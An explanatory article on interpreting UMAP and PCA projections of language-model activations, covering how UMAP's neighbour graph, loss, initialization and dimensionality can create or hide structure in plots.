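# Whether 3D UMAP projections of model activations show real structure or artefacts of the projection

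## What is being projected, and what it would mean for the picture to be right

Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP), introduced by McInnes and colleagues in 2018, is an algorithm that lays out high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions so that people can look at it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use it to plot activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The plots often contain balls, curves, sheets or separate clusters of points. Sometimes these shapes come close to showing how the network organises what it has learned. In other cases they result from the algorithm, its settings, or an earlier choice about which numbers to plot.

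### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that change them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector.

The smaller of the two models in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore produces ten activation vectors at layer 16. Each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer, with the 4,096 numbers as its coordinates. Larger models have activation spaces with more dimensions, such as 16,384 for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Ten points are too few to show a meaningful shape, so a researcher runs many sentences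 through the model and collects a point cloud, the finite set of vectors that goes into the plot.

Much of this work takes its vectors from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of a token's original embedding (its starting list of numbers) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its result to it. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, together with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no particular meaning by itself. At best, a picture can preserve the relations between points: distances, angles, and which points lie near each other.

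A layer number, such as "layer 12", doesn't fully specify which activations were projected. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) plots activations from the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa. Its web version, on ICLR Blogposts, lists six places within each block of the network where one can record a vector. Two of these are the outputs of the block's main components, before the model adds them to the residual stream. The components are attention, which moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In plots of those outputs, attention vectors occupied one region and MLP vectors another. This separation does not imply two such regions in the residual stream, where each vector already contains contributions from both components.

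The structure in a plot can also depend on which layer the activations came from. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) describes plots of a model's activations on versions of one dataset in several languages. The points clustered by language near the input and output, but the languages mixed in the intermediate layers. The claim that the model groups text by language therefore holds only at some layers, and a single plot can support it only for the layer plotted.

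### Point clouds with similar names

Papers speak of plotting a model's "representations" or its "latent space" when the points may stand for quite different things.

The most direct choice is to plot one point per token, but researchers usually process the vectors first. Ning and colleagues found that the vector at the first position of a text is so much longer than the others that it squashes everything else in a plot, so they often left it out. For some plots they rescaled every vector to length one, which puts all the points on the surface of a sphere whatever shape they formed originally. They also compressed the LLaMa vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before running UMAP. Out of 5.8 million vectors, they fitted each UMAP layout on a random 100,000 and plotted another 500,000. None of this is improper, but the input to UMAP already differed somewhat from the raw activations.

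In other plots, each point is an average over many activations. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens from the fiftieth on, then over all the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the mean across emotions from each emotion's average and removed directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most. This left one vector per emotion, so their UMAP plot has 171 points.

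A gap between two of those points is weak evidence that the tokens behind them are separated. Two emotions can have distinct averages while their individual activation vectors overlap heavily, just as the average heights of two nations can differ by several centimetres while most individuals could belong to either. The choice of what to average over also affects which shapes can appear. When Ning and colleagues averaged over many passages of text, they removed the differences between passages, and a wavy pattern that follows token position stood out in GPT-2. Averaging over positions would have removed that pattern and kept the differences between passages.

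Plots of sparse autoencoder features are further removed from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, lightly simplified, the reconstruction of an activation vector **x** is

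x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a feature vector of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that feature is active on the input. The strengths are never negative, and nearly all are zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on an earlier Claude model, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

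A UMAP of SAE features plots the vectors dᵢ, so each point is an entry in the SAE's dictionary rather than a token or sentence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation in text, uses such a plot and describes it as exploratory and qualitative.

Suppose the activation vectors for some concept lie on a circle. An SAE, whose feature strengths cannot be negative, can rebuild the whole circle from four feature vectors, one for each compass direction in the circle's plane. A point to the north-east, for example, is some amount of "north" plus some amount of "east". A plot of a thousand activations would show a ring, but a plot of the features would show only four separate points. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a messier case from a real language model, in which activations for words lie along a curve ordered by how well the words rhyme with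 "door". An SAE rebuilt that curve from 23 features with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" or the word "Corporate" in titles, none of them about rhyme.

Structure among feature vectors can also lack a counterpart in the activations. About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-feature dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, yet each has a vector that could be plotted. Dictionary size also affects density. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a cluster of points in that part of a feature plot partly reflects the number of features the researchers chose.

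### Shadows and rearrangements

The oldest standard way to flatten a point cloud is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction w₁ along which the cloud varies most, then the direction w₂ of greatest variation among those perpendicular to w₁, then w₃ in the same way. With the centre of the cloud as the origin, a point x lands in the three-dimensional plot at

(w₁·x, w₂·x, w₃·x).

Each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of the original 4,096 numbers, with the same weights for every point. This projects the points onto the directions in which they are most spread out.

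A PCA projection can bring two points closer together but can never move them further apart. If two groups are ten units apart in the plot, they are at least ten units apart in the full space, though ten units may be small next to the distances within each group. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along a direction it omits. The plot often omits a lot. For the 171 emotion vectors, the first two principal components account for 26% and 15% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out 59%.

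Unlike PCA, UMAP builds a graph of near neighbours in the full space and then arranges the points in two or three dimensions to match that graph. The result may not look like the original cloud of points from any angle. Its axes have no fixed meaning, and distances between points can grow as well as shrink, so a gap in a UMAP plot doesn't guarantee a gap in the full space, as it would in a PCA plot. But UMAP can show curved or tangled arrangements that PCA would blur together.

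Ning and colleagues used UMAP to compare attention with MLP outputs, but switched to PCA to study the geometry of token position because UMAP does not meaningfully preserve Euclidean shapes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which applies UMAP to measurements called susceptibilities rather than to activations, states that no method can accurately reflect high-dimensional geometry in two or three dimensions. It draws conclusions only about large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other in both the plot and the full space.

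### Where the colours come from

PCA and standard UMAP do not take category labels as input, and the researcher adds colours after the layout is finished. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) shows three-dimensional UMAP plots in which each point is a sentence, coloured by its annotated "energy" score. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) prints the same layouts twice, coloured once by a margin that is high where the model's prediction is confident and once by the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty.

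Colour can still be evidence, because if an algorithm that never had the labels puts most points of one label together, the vectors probably carry information related to that label or to something correlated with it, such as sentence length or vocabulary. How the labels are arranged is a separate question from what shape the points form, since colour can change smoothly from blue to red across a featureless ball, and a sharply separate island can contain every colour.

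Sometimes the colours come from a clustering algorithm, and these need more caution. The groups in the emotion plot come from k-means, which divides points into however many groups the user requests. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several numbers of groups and show ten. The groups make sense (joy is with excitement, and grief with melancholy), but the ten colours aren't evidence that the points naturally form ten groups.

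### Three claims

When someone points at a UMAP plot and says "the model represents this as a loop", the sentence can carry any of three claims.

1. The plot has a shape. Anyone can check this by looking, or by rotating the plot if it is three-dimensional.
2. The point cloud has that shape in the full activation space. For a loop, this means roughly that one can put the vectors in an order where each lies close to the next and the last lies close to the first, with no shortcuts across the middle, as measured in all 4,096 dimensions.
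3. The model's computation depends on the shape. If the loop were different, the output would differ in a corresponding way.

A UMAP plot can have a shape that the activations lack. Suppose a researcher collects one activation vector for each date of the year, from 365 prompts that differ only in the date. In the full space the vectors form a closed loop, with each date next to its neighbours and 31 December next to 1 January. UMAP happens to lay them out as a horseshoe whose open ends are 14 and 15 August. Rotating the plot does not close the gap, but in the activation space those two dates are as close as any other consecutive pair. A reader who concluded that the model treats mid-August as a break in the year would be mistaking a feature of the layout for a feature of the activations.

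*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives an example of tears of this sort. It uses Aligned UMAP, a variant that ties each layer's layout to the previous layer's, to project activations from the language model Qwen3-4B as it works on addition problems. The points form ten large clusters, each made up of ten small ones, until layer 24, where they collapse into an ellipse that appears in fragments. The paper attributes the fragments to Aligned UMAP's penalty on large movements between layers, which keeps points near their old clusters and so tears the new shape.

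The cloud can also have a shape that the model never uses. Suppose that at layer 20 of some model, all vectors from British texts have the value +5 along a certain direction and all vectors from American texts have −5. The two groups are separate in the full space, so any faithful plot will show them. Suppose also that every later layer, including the last step that turns the vector into a prediction, gives that direction a weight of zero. Swapping +5 for −5 in any vector would then leave the model's next-token probabilities unchanged. Unused structure like this is plausible because, as Elhage and colleagues note, information in the residual stream persists until some layer actively deletes it.

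Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* draws the same distinction between features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the cloud, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. This distinction mattered in the emotion study. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the tidy geometry of their vectors, because they expected that a simple embedding model applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show something similar. Part of the structure may come from the language itself. To find out whether Claude used the vectors, they had to alter its activations and measure the effect on its output.

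## How UMAP turns activations into a layout

UMAP first builds a weighted graph that links each activation vector to its nearest neighbours, then computes the layout from that graph alone. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive both stages from topology and category theory, but they also describe them as operations on a weighted graph. The graph description is enough to follow what happens to the activations and where UMAP loses information.

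### Choosing a distance

UMAP finds neighbours using a measure of distance between vectors that the user chooses. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it depends on their directions but not their lengths.

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance can reverse which points count as close. Two vectors of lengths 10 and 100 in the same direction are 90 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart in Euclidean distance and 0.5 apart in cosine distance.

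Language models produce very long vectors at the first position of a text, and these outliers can affect a UMAP based on Euclidean distance but not one based on cosine distance. Ning and colleagues fed LLaMa its vocabulary one token at a time and found that the vast majority of tokens get such a vector when they come first, so the effect isn't limited to the special marker that opens every text. They used cosine distance for their own UMAP plots, citing the hypothesis that models represent features as directions.

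The outliers affect UMAP differently from PCA. In PCA, a few very long vectors can account for most of the variance and so determine the main axes. UMAP uses only nearby distances, so a long vector can't stretch the whole plot in the same way. But if the sample contains many first-position vectors that point in roughly the same direction, their nearest neighbours will be one another, and they will form a separate group. A reader could then mistake a group based on position in the text for a category of meaning.

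Cosine distance has drawbacks too, because it discards any information carried by an activation's length. It also depends on the origin, so subtracting the average vector from every point changes the angles between them but not the Euclidean distances. Two plots of the same activations can therefore start from different neighbours if one researcher centred the data and the other did not.

### From distances to a weighted graph

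UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point xᵢ with a fast approximate search. The user sets k through the parameter n_neighbors, which is 15 by default. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) points out that the software counts a point as its own first neighbour, so a setting of 15 means 14 others.

UMAP then works out two numbers for each point. The first, ρᵢ, is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour (leaving out exact duplicates). The second, σᵢ, is a local unit of length. UMAP picks σᵢ so that the weights of the links from xᵢ to its neighbours add up to log₂ k, where the weight of the link from xᵢ to xⱼ is

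p(i→j) = exp( −max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ ).

With k = 15, the weights from each point add up to about 3.9. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, because its distance minus ρᵢ is zero. So even an outlier has one full-strength link, and the layout tends to put it next to another point.

The local unit σᵢ removes differences in density. Suppose the vectors for legal texts form a tight clump, and the vectors for poems form a clump with the same arrangement but ten times as wide. Every distance among the poems is ten times as large, so ρᵢ and σᵢ are too, and the factor of ten cancels in the formula. The two clumps get identical weights, so nothing in the weights makes UMAP draw one larger than the other. McInnes and colleagues built the method this way because their theory assumes that the data are spread evenly over a manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional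 analogue). Real data rarely are, so UMAP redefines distance around each point so that the assumption holds. The size of a clump in the plot is therefore a poor guide to how much its activations vary.

The two directions of a link usually have different weights, since each point measures with its own unit. UMAP combines them into one:

pᵢⱼ = p(i→j) + p(j→i) − p(i→j)·p(j→i).

Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) treats each weight as the probability that a directed link exists. The combined weight for two points is then the probability that at least one of the two directed links between them exists. If only one of those links has a weight, the combined link keeps that weight.

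All other pairs get a weight of exactly zero. With the default setting, only about a million of the roughly five billion pairs in a cloud of 100,000 points are linked. After this step, it makes no difference whether two unlinked points were 20 or 200 units apart.

### Six objects and three graphs

Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. It has six objects, with these distances between them:

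| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Objects 1, 2 and 3 look like one group and objects 4, 5 and 6 like another. Objects 2 and 4 are in different groups, but they are 0.75 apart, the same distance that separates object 6 from both 4 and 5 in its own group.

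Herrmann and colleagues look for the groups with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins objects within a chosen threshold distance of each other. They require an object to have at least two others within the threshold before a cluster can grow from it. No threshold on the original distances recovers both groups. At 0.75, the link between objects 2 and 4 merges everything into one cluster. At 0.74, objects 4, 5 and 6 no longer have enough close neighbours, and DBSCAN labels them as noise.

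In the UMAP graph with k = 6, every object is a neighbour of every other. Objects 2 and 4 are 0.75 apart. Object 2 has its nearest neighbour at 0.5 and a local unit of about 0.43, so the weight from its side is exp(−0.25/0.43), or 0.56. Object 4 has its nearest neighbour at 0.7 and a local unit of about 0.18, so the weight from its side is 0.76. The combined weight is 0.90. Links inside the two groups have weights of 0.95 or 1, and the remaining links between the groups range from 0.19 to 0.58. Herrmann and colleagues subtract each weight from 1 to get a dissimilarity and run DBSCAN again, which now finds the two groups for any threshold from 0.01 to 0.09.

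With k = 3, each object's list contains only two others. All the links between the groups vanish except the one between objects 2 and 4, whose weight drops to 0.58, and the range of working thresholds widens to 0.01–0.42. The weights from each object must add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and the nearest neighbour gets 1, so the second neighbour gets 0.58 almost regardless of its distance. The link also depends on how a tie is broken. Object 4's nearest neighbour is object 5, and objects 2 and 6 are tied for second. If object 6 had been chosen, the graph would have split into two separate pieces.

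With k = 2, each object has one other object as its neighbour, with a weight of 1. No links remain between the groups, and DBSCAN finds the groups at any threshold from 0.01 to 0.99.

All of this happens before UMAP places a single point. Herrmann and colleagues then ran the layout stage 25 times for each k and averaged the lower and upper ends of the working ranges:

| k | Thresholds that find both groups, on the graph | The same, on the finished layout (average) |
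|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.83–1.03 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.42 | 0.70–6.76 |
| 2 | 0.01–0.99 | 0.79–20.94 |

A dissimilarity on the graph can't exceed 1, while distances in a layout have no upper limit, so part of the jump to 20.94 between the columns is a change of scale. The trend down each column is more informative. The gap between the groups grew as k shrank, even though the six objects and their input distances stayed the same.

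This helps Herrmann and colleagues, who want a clustering algorithm to find groups easily. It's less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a gap in a plot of activations exists in the activations themselves. Objects 2 and 4 are actually close, but the graph at k = 2 doesn't show it.

McInnes and colleagues describe the choice of k as a trade-off. Small values keep fine detail but tend to break the graph into pieces and can turn random noise into apparent structure. Large values show the broad arrangement but average out the detail. The algorithm does not determine which value is right. Topos Institute notes that users may well try several values and keep the picture that looks best, which makes it hard to know how much of the picture came from the data.

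### From the graph to the picture

In the second stage, UMAP searches for positions in the plot that agree with the graph. The parameter n_components sets how many coordinates each point gets, usually two or three. It affects only this stage, so for the same activations and the same k, UMAP fits the 2D and 3D layouts to the same graph.

UMAP needs a way to compare distances in the plot with weights in the graph. It converts the distance d between two plotted points into a similarity between 0 and 1:

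qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a·d^(2b)).

The constants a and b come from the parameter min_dist. UMAP starts from a target curve that equals 1 for distances d up to min_dist and then falls off as exp(−(d − min_dist)). It picks the a and b that bring the smooth formula closest to that curve. A smaller min_dist packs the points into denser clumps without changing the graph. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist an essentially aesthetic parameter.

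McInnes and colleagues give a ≈ 1.929 and b ≈ 0.7915 as the result of UMAP's default settings, and Herrmann and colleagues repeat these values while running UMAP with min_dist at its default of 0.1. However, the values correspond to a min_dist of about 0.001. Fitting the curve again for a min_dist of 0.1 gives a ≈ 1.58 and b ≈ 0.90. At a plot distance of 0.5, the target curve for that setting is at 0.67, while the refitted constants give 0.69 and the published ones give 0.61. UMAP calculates the constants from min_dist on every run, so the error mainly affects people who copy the published values by hand.

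To score a layout, McInnes and colleagues use cross-entropy. Leaving out terms that don't depend on where the points are, the loss is

−Σ [ pᵢⱼ·log qᵢⱼ + (1 − pᵢⱼ)·log(1 − qᵢⱼ) ],

summed over all pairs of points. The first part is large when two strongly linked points are far apart, so reducing it pulls them together. The second is large when two unlinked points are close, so reducing it pushes them apart. For any single pair, the loss is lowest when qᵢⱼ equals pᵢⱼ. On paper, then, UMAP tries to reproduce every weight in the graph as a similarity in the plot.

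### The loss that UMAP actually minimises

Calculating the push between five billion pairs would take too long, so UMAP never adds up this loss. Instead, on each pass through the graph, it selects each link with a probability equal to the link's weight and moves the two ends towards each other. It then pushes one of the two ends away from a few points (five by default) drawn at random from the whole dataset. The steps get smaller with every pass until the points stop moving.

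Damrich and Hamprecht calculated what this procedure minimises on average. The pull comes out as intended, but the push is much weaker than the formula above implies. Where the stated loss has 1 − pᵢⱼ in front of the second logarithm, the sampled version has

rᵢⱼ = (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)·m / 2n,

where Dᵢ is the total weight of the links at point i (close to log₂ k), m is the number of random points per link, and n is the number of points in the dataset. Strictly, this result holds for a version of UMAP that also moves the randomly drawn points, a change that made no qualitative difference to the layouts they tested.

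The push weakens as the dataset grows because n is in the denominator. In single-cell gene activity data from embryos of the worm *C. elegans*, Damrich and Hamprecht found that 1 − pᵢⱼ averaged 0.9999, while rᵢⱼ never exceeded 0.0043. For 100,000 activation vectors at the default settings, rᵢⱼ is about 0.0002. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) describes the two losses in the same way and reports experiments in which the stated loss pushes points apart too strongly.

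The weaker push changes what UMAP aims for. The best similarity for a pair is no longer pᵢⱼ but

pᵢⱼ / (pᵢⱼ + rᵢⱼ).

With rᵢⱼ at 0.0002, a weak link of 0.2 has a target of 0.999 and a strong link of 0.9 has a target of 0.9998. Pairs without a link have a target of 0. The graded weights therefore produce almost binary targets. The weights still affect how often UMAP pulls on a link, but the targets favour placing nearly all linked pairs as close together as possible.

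Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on the worm data by inverting the weights, so that each cell's furthest listed neighbour got the largest weight and its nearest got the smallest. The layout looked much the same as the original, and they judged it slightly better, if anything. So UMAP mostly uses the list of which points are linked.

The weights would keep some of their influence in a dataset as small as the one in the emotion plot by Sofroniew and colleagues, which has 171 points. At the default settings, rᵢⱼ would be about 0.11, and links with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 would have targets of about 0.64 and 0.89. However, McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than about 500 points, because the approximate neighbour search and the random sampling can both lead to poor layouts.

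The strong pull visibly thins shapes out. Damrich and Hamprecht drew 1,000 points evenly from a flat ring shaped like a washer and had UMAP lay them out in two dimensions. The data were already two-dimensional, so a perfect method could have left them unchanged, and UMAP even started from the original positions. It kept the ring but shrank its width almost to a line. In the worm data, a group called seam cells also spread out in two dimensions in a PCA plot but formed nearly a line under UMAP. A thin curve in a UMAP plot of activations can therefore come from a wider band.

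The ring also shows how far UMAP's procedure departs from its stated goal of minimising the loss given in its paper. On that loss, where lower is better, UMAP's thin ring scored about 70,200 and the original ring about 136,300. A layout with every point infinitely far from every other would have scored about 63,000, so UMAP would scatter the points if it minimised this loss.

A large dataset has vastly more unlinked pairs than links, so at full strength the push would overwhelm the pull. Sampling makes the two similar in total size, which is probably why the shortcut does so well. Damrich and Hamprecht tentatively suggest that this balance, rather than the theory behind the weights, accounts for UMAP's success.

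### Where the overall arrangement comes from

UMAP pulls only linked points together and pushes randomly chosen points apart, so these forces contain little information about which groups should be near each other across the whole plot. Much of that arrangement comes from the points' starting positions.

By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout, also called Laplacian eigenmaps. It treats the neighbour graph as a matrix and uses the matrix's eigenvectors as coordinates, three of them for a 3D plot. These coordinates change little between linked points, so points joined by short chains of links start near each other. UMAP can also start from random positions.

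In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman compared spectral and random starts on 7,000 points drawn from a circle with a tiny amount of noise. UMAP produced a circle from the spectral start. From a random start, with every other setting at its default, it produced a tangled web with several tears. Both runs used the same kind of neighbour graph, which contained the circle, but pulling neighbours together from the random start was not enough to recover it.

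They then reran a published comparison on three datasets of between 320,000 and 820,000 cells. The original study, by Becht and colleagues, had concluded that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE, an older method that also arranges points by their neighbours. But the study had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman tried both kinds of start for both methods. They measured how well distances in the plot correlated with distances in the original data, and how closely layouts of random subsamples matched the layout of the full dataset. For UMAP the results were:

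| Dataset | Distance correlation, spectral start | Distance correlation, random start | Match between runs, spectral start | Match between runs, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samusik | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Wong | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Han | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

t-SNE's scores rose similarly when it started from a PCA projection instead of random positions. Kobak and Linderman concluded that UMAP's apparent advantage came entirely from its starting positions.

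These data come from cells rather than activations, and the size of the effect may well differ for a language model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of data. A plot that looks the same every time is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the runs had started from unrelated layouts. If two runs start from nearly the same spectral layout, they place the same groups next to each other partly because of their starting positions.

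The spectral start is computed from the neighbour graph, and so from the activations. It can recover a large shape when the graph is connected, as it did with the circle. When a small k breaks the graph into separate pieces, no links show how to place them relative to one another, and McInnes and colleagues note that the spectral method then needs special care. Even for the cell dataset with the highest correlation of the three, 0.70, distances in the plot account for only about half of the variance in the original distances.

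### Axes and relative positions

The loss depends only on distances between plotted points. Rotating or reflecting the finished layout doesn't change the loss, so the axes have no fixed meaning. UMAP also has no equivalent of the weights that relate each PCA axis to the original activation values. McInnes and colleagues recommend PCA or another linear method to anyone who needs to interpret the dimensions.

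UMAP can also change the positions of whole groups relative to one another. Herrmann and colleagues placed 30,000 points on three spheres nested inside each other and laid them out in two dimensions. UMAP separated the spheres cleanly, with more empty space between them than in the original, but it lost the nesting, and the groups' relative positions varied from one layout to the next. Each group was roughly circular with k = 15 and had a less regular outline with k = 7. Some distortion is unavoidable when a sphere is shown on a flat plot. A flat plot could still have shown the nesting as three circles inside one another, but UMAP had no links between the spheres that would have placed them that way.

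Topos Institute points out another loss of information. The theory behind UMAP describes a shape by its points, the links between them, and filled triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. To save computation, the software keeps only the points and links. A triangle of three linked points therefore looks the same in the graph whether it is filled or empty, and Topos Institute argues that a hollow sphere may likewise be indistinguishable from a solid ball. This is less of a problem with many points, because a solid ball, unlike a hollow sphere, has interior points that add their own links. With few points, or a k large enough to link points across the hollow, the difference can disappear from the graph before the layout begins.

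## Why categories can overlap in two dimensions and separate in three

Two categories of activations sometimes overlap in a 2D UMAP plot but are well separated in a 3D plot of the same activations. This can look as though one category was behind the other in the 2D plot and the third axis restored the missing depth.

A 2D PCA plot is the 3D plot viewed along its third axis. Going from 2D to 3D leaves each point's coordinates w₁·x and w₂·x unchanged and adds w₃·x. If two categories overlap on the first two axes and separate on the third, they are also separate along the direction w₃ in the original activations.

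UMAP searches for positions in 2D and in 3D separately. If the neighbour graph is connected, the default starting positions in 2D are the same as those in 3D without the last coordinate, apart from possible sign flips and a little random noise. But UMAP moves each pair of points by an amount that depends on their distance in the layout, and the third coordinate changes that distance, so the two searches soon diverge. There may be no angle from which the finished 3D layout looks like the 2D one.

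UMAP fits its 2D and 3D layouts to the same graph, so any difference between them arises in the layout stage. A third dimension can reveal more of the graph's structure, but it adds no information about the activations.

### How much fits in a plane

Every 2D layout is also a 3D layout whose third coordinates are all zero, so the best 3D layout fits the graph at least as well as the best 2D one. How much better it fits depends on how the groups relate to one another.

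Suppose several categories are all equally far apart. Three of them fit in a plane, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four need three dimensions, where they form a regular tetrahedron. The closest arrangement of four in a plane is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In general, k equidistant groups need k − 1 dimensions, so ten groups need nine.

This is most of a problem for methods designed to preserve distances. Ten equidistant groups of equal size span nine dimensions, with the same between-group variance in each. A 2D PCA plot can show only two-ninths of that variance and a 3D plot one-third, so groups that are far apart in the full space can overlap in both plots.

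UMAP is less constrained, because it has no target distance for points without a link. It can place ten unlinked groups in a plane without overlap. But the distances between them can't all be equal, so some groups end up next to each other and others at opposite ends of the plot. A reader could easily mistake this for a difference in similarity. The same thing happens in 3D with more than four groups.

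Links between groups are a bigger problem for UMAP. Suppose that activations for legal, financial, medical, culinary and sporting texts form five dense groups, and that a thin bridge of points joins each pair, making ten bridges in all. If five points in a plane are each joined to all the others, at least two of the lines must cross, however they bend (a standard result in graph theory). In three dimensions, the lines can pass over one another.

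Where two bridges cross in a 2D plot, texts about financial law might land among texts about athletes' diets, even though the graph has no links between them. UMAP can avoid the crossing only by distorting something else, such as tearing one of the bridges. The number of crossings grows quickly with the number of groups. Ten groups with a bridge between every pair have 45 bridges, which must cross at least 60 times in a plane.

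A 2D layout can also lack room around a category that is closely related to many others. At most six discs can touch a central disc of the same size in a plane, while up to twelve balls can touch a central ball of the same size in space. If a central group is linked to ten others and all the groups take up equal space, a 3D layout can fit all ten around it. In 2D, four of them would have to lie further out or overlap with another group.

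### Getting past other groups

Even when a good 2D layout exists, UMAP may not find it. UMAP moves points in steps that shrink as it runs, so points that start on the wrong side of another group may not get past that group before the steps become too small.

In a plane, a long thin group can act as a wall. The links of a point on the wrong side pull it towards its neighbours on the other side, while the points in the wall push it back whenever it comes close. If the steps shrink before the point gets through, it may stay on the wrong side or on top of the wall. In 3D, the point can go round, because a curve doesn't divide space as it divides a plane. (A sheet of points could still block the way.)

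UMAP does get stuck in practice. For example, when Kobak and Linderman started it from random positions, it turned a simple circle into a tangled web. But this doesn't show how often a third dimension would have helped, and the argument about walls is based on geometry rather than measurements.

Research on graph drawing, which lays out networks as dots joined by lines, offers some indirect support. Van Wageningen, Mchedlidze and Telea (2024), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Viewpoint-Based 3D Graph Drawing*, found that for some families of graphs, many views of a 3D drawing make better flat pictures than a drawing made directly in 2D. UMAP's second stage is also a kind of graph drawing, though its forces differ and its graphs are often much larger.

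### A random third axis adds little

A third dimension helps in UMAP because UMAP can rearrange the points. It helps much less in a method that cannot, such as a random linear projection, which maps the data onto randomly chosen directions.

Take two classes of activation vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Each class is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 20 apart. After projection onto q random perpendicular directions, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the centres is

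20·√(q / 4096),

which is 0.44 in 2D and 0.54 in 3D. The plain averages are slightly lower, at 0.39 and 0.50. The spread within each class is still 1, so the classes overlap almost completely in both plots. With the centres 0.44 apart, someone who guessed each point's class from the nearer centre would be right about 59% of the time. At 0.54, the figure is 61%. In the full space, the same method would make practically no mistakes. Keeping the centres 4 standard deviations apart, enough for about 98% accuracy, would typically take 164 random directions.

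Tian, Zhai and colleagues (2021) saw something similar with real data in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of 2D and 3D Projection Techniques*. They applied 29 techniques to a dataset of 6,497 wines with 11 measurements each. Most techniques showed two clusters, but a sparse random projection showed no clear pattern in either 2D or 3D.

PCA separates the classes better than random directions do. If the two classes in the example are the same size, the variance is 101 along the line between their centres and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Given enough points, the first principal component would align closely with that line, and that axis alone would be enough to separate the classes.

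With a linear method such as PCA, adding a third axis can still separate categories that overlap in 2D if the direction that separates them is the third component. In Tian and colleagues' plots of the wines, a version of PCA that processes data in batches showed no structure in 2D and two clear clusters in 3D. In this case it is accurate to picture one category behind another, because the third axis is a direction in the data.

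### Data with no third dimension to reveal

Herrmann and colleagues tested UMAP on a synthetic dataset called the "impossible" data, which is reputed to be very hard to cluster. The original points form seven clusters of different densities in a plane, including nested circles and two intertwined spirals. Because the data have only two dimensions, a third axis in the layout cannot correspond to anything in them.

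They ran DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm from their six-object example, on the original points, a 2D UMAP and a 3D UMAP. They used k = 5 for both layouts and tried threshold distances from 0.01 to 15. No threshold recovered all seven clusters from the original points.

The 2D UMAP did better but still did not separate the clusters correctly. It unrolled the two spirals but placed them very near each other, and it opened a wider gap inside one of the other clusters. Any threshold large enough to keep that cluster whole therefore merged the spirals.

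With the 3D UMAP, DBSCAN recovered all seven clusters perfectly, and the result depended less on the threshold. The third dimension gave UMAP room to separate groups that it had crowded together in two dimensions.

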